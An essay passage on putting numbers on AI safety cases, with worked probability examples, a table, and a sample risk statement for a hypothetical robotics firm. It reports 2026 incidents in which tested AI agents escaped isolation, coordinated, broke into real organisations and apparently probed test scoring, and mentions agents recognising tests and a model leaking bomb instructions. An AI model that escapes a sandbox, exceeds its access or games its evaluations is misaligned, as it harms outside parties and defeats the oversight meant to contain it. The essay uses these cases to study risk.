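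Safety claims for advanced AI are hard to state partly because developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, whereas engineers specify what an aircraft control system will do before they build it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that use it, so the system in service may no longer be the one the safety case describes.

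Some researchers assume that a model may be untrustworthy and argue that monitoring and restrictions will still stop it from doing harm. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), researchers had published a structure for this kind of safety case as of October 2026, but nobody had demonstrated one.

### Agents that got out of their tests

The simplest restriction is isolation. If an AI agent can't reach any real system, a developer can safely let it attempt dangerous things in a test. Several incidents in 2026 showed that this argument can fail.

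In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic in September. That month, an OpenAI agent in a training run also reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

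We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many tests the developers ran, but we can use them to judge how much confidence the isolation arguments deserved. Suppose five developers each relied on such an argument, and the arguments would fail independently. The chance that two or more would fail is about 0.1% if each argument deserved 99% confidence, and about 8% if each deserved 90%. Five is an arbitrary number, but two developers' arguments did fail within months of each other, which is much more likely if the right level of confidence was nearer 90%, or lower.

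Barrett and colleagues see the Hugging Face break-in as more a security engineering problem than a new conceptual one. If so, engineers can probably prevent a repeat. But an assessor who trusted the isolation was still wrong, whatever the cause, and most of the analysis errors described earlier were ordinary mistakes too.

The incidents are also a reason for safety claims to cover the period before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, but the agents in July were still being tested. A claim about deployment alone could be true even if a model caused harm weeks before release, so exposure should be counted from when a model first gets tools and a network connection.

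### Ninety per cent confidence in 1 in 10,000

Suppose RobotCorp finishes its safety case, and independent reviewers are 90% confident in it. If it is wrong, they put the chance of unacceptable harm in three months at 1 in 10. Averaging over the sound and unsound cases, as for the collider, gives

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01009,

or about 1 in 100. The company claimed 1 in 10,000, and a person who accepts everything the reviewers said should expect a risk a hundred times higher.

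The 1 in 10 is a guess, but the record can't exclude it. Suppose none of the six incidents above caused harm on the scale that RobotCorp defines. If an escaped agent had a 1 in 10 chance of doing so, six harmless escapes would still have a 53% probability. The 95% upper confidence bound from six harmless escapes is 39%, and that assumes the six were independent. The table shows the effect of other choices:

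| Confidence in the argument | 1 in 10 if it is wrong | 1 in 100 if it is wrong | 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 99% | 1 in 910 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 9,900 |

Cutting the doubt tenfold lowers the risk almost exactly as much as making harm ten times less likely in the case where the argument is wrong. For RobotCorp, the second is probably easier. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% would take 99.86% confidence in each of seven parts, while limiting a robot arm's force and speed in hardware is routine engineering and works whether or not anyone understands the agent. None of the figures gets down to 1 in 10,000, because the failure rate claimed by the argument is already close to that limit before the doubt is added.

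### For and against a number

Murray and colleagues give several reasons for stating a risk as a number rather than calling it "low", even when the estimate rests largely on judgement. With numbers, people can compare an AI risk with better-studied risks, regulators can set a limit and enforce it, and experts can find out where they disagree. For example, two reviewers might both sign a report that rates a risk "low" and not discover until they write down numbers that one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

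The most common objection is that no AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there is nothing to calculate from. This is a good reason to distrust a precise figure for the whole risk, but a weaker reason to leave out figures for the parts a company can measure, such as how often reviewers miss deliberately planted faults. Some developers avoid an absolute figure by claiming that a model is no more dangerous than the system it replaces, but Lee and colleagues point out that often nobody certified the older system as safe.

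Experts also disagree about whether and how an AI catastrophe could happen. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that came out of a conference of more than 100 people, notes that some experts consider loss of control in the next several years implausible and others consider it likely. Suppose one expert puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 30%. The average is about 15%, which neither expert believes and which comes almost entirely from the higher estimate. Publishing both estimates with their assumptions is more honest. It may also show that the disagreement doesn't matter to the decision. If society would accept a risk of at most 0.01%, for example, both estimates exceed that limit.

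Numerical estimates can also suggest false precision, because a reader may take "1 in 10,000" for a measurement. Wide bands deal with this problem. Murray and colleagues describe another research group's scheme that sorts likelihoods into bands covering orders of magnitude. A company that knows the limit can adjust its assumptions until its estimate meets it, which is the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues fear. Using words instead of numbers doesn't prevent this, since a company can relabel a "moderate" risk as "low", and people are less likely to notice. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed beforehand.

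The *Singapore Consensus* expresses hope that AI will one day have quantified risk limits like those for jet engines and reactors. It concludes that, with today's models and methods, such techniques can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave. It also says that current tests can't rule out a given harmful ability. One model was found, after its release, to give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. For now, a developer can honestly publish bounds from tests and a judged probability with its reasons, but nobody knows enough to support an aviation-style figure for a whole AI system.

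### When nobody can learn from the failure

NASA redesigned the Shuttle after losing Challenger, but after an irreversible harm, such as a permanent loss of control over an AI system, people would have no chance to redesign the system. Grounding the new rocket after its first failure sharply cut its expected losses, but the same rule would be useless here. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of at least one failure over the whole period of use.

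Take the same numbers for an irreversible catastrophe: 90% confidence in 1 in 10,000 per quarter, and 1 in 10 per quarter if the argument is wrong. If one system runs for five years, the chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9999^20) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 9%.

Nearly all of the five-year chance of catastrophic failure comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. If the system runs for five years without such a failure, the chance that its argument is wrong falls from 10% to 1.3%. But developers replace their models every few months. If each quarter brings a new model with an independent 10% chance that its safety argument is wrong, the old models' record doesn't reduce that chance, and the five-year chance of catastrophic failure rises to 18%.

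The doubts are probably related, however. Different developers' models learn from similar data by similar methods, and Feakins and colleagues found that published AI safety cases build on the same few papers. By the arithmetic above, a shared doubt lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it weakens every plan in which one system guards another, just as a shared fault weakened the backup units. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model and another developer's monitor to fail in the same quarter, and the figures above apply to each. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance is about 1 in 9,800. If both systems depend on the same assumption, which may be mistaken, the chance is 1 in 1,000. If that assumption is wrong, every developer is exposed at once, and no unaffected developer can take over.

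Developers can't learn from the catastrophe itself, so they have to learn from lesser events. The escapes of 2026 are the best evidence so far about isolation. Counting them as passed tests because the damage was limited would repeat NASA's mistake with the eroded O-rings.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. They want research into AI systems that people can prove safe, because today's models are too opaque for strong guarantees. Until such systems exist, a developer whose model could do irreversible harm has only an estimate of the probability of that harm, and most of that probability comes from the chance that the safety argument is wrong.

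### A complete statement

RobotCorp could make the following statement, which covers the points listed earlier for rockets and uses the reviewers' figures from the worked example. The test results and the outside team are invented. The team would have an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one, and would never report a flaw that isn't there.

> We estimate a chance of about 1 in 100 that our coding agent will cause unacceptable harm (a death, more than one casualty, or a loss of more than $10 million) from 1 January to 31 March 2027, including later harm from code it writes in that period. The estimate applies to one version of the model, with its present tools and permissions, writing software for our factory robots while two engineers review each safety-related change. It expires on 31 March, or as soon as anyone changes the model, its tools or its permissions. Our reviewers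 are 90% confident in our safety argument, which puts the chance at 1 in 10,000. If the argument is wrong, they assume 1 in 10. Our 95% credible interval runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and nearly all of the 1 in 100 comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The 90% and the 1 in 10 are judgements. In 3,000 simulated work sessions, the agent did nothing that would have caused such harm. If those sessions were independent and resembled real work, they rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 per session, at 95% confidence. We expect 20,000 real sessions, so the tests alone cannot support our estimate. The agent may also have recognised some of the sessions as tests. We have not covered deliberate misuse by our staff, attempts by the agent to influence them, or harm that the same model causes elsewhere. Three months without harm would lower our estimate only to about 1 in 110, while an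 outside review that found no serious flaw would lower it to about 1 in 440. If the agent reaches any system outside its permissions, we will shut it down and treat our argument as wrong, which would raise the estimate to 1 in 10. Because our estimate exceeds our limit of 1 in 10,000, we are asking for money to build physical limits into the robots and to pay for the outside review, not for approval to use the agent.
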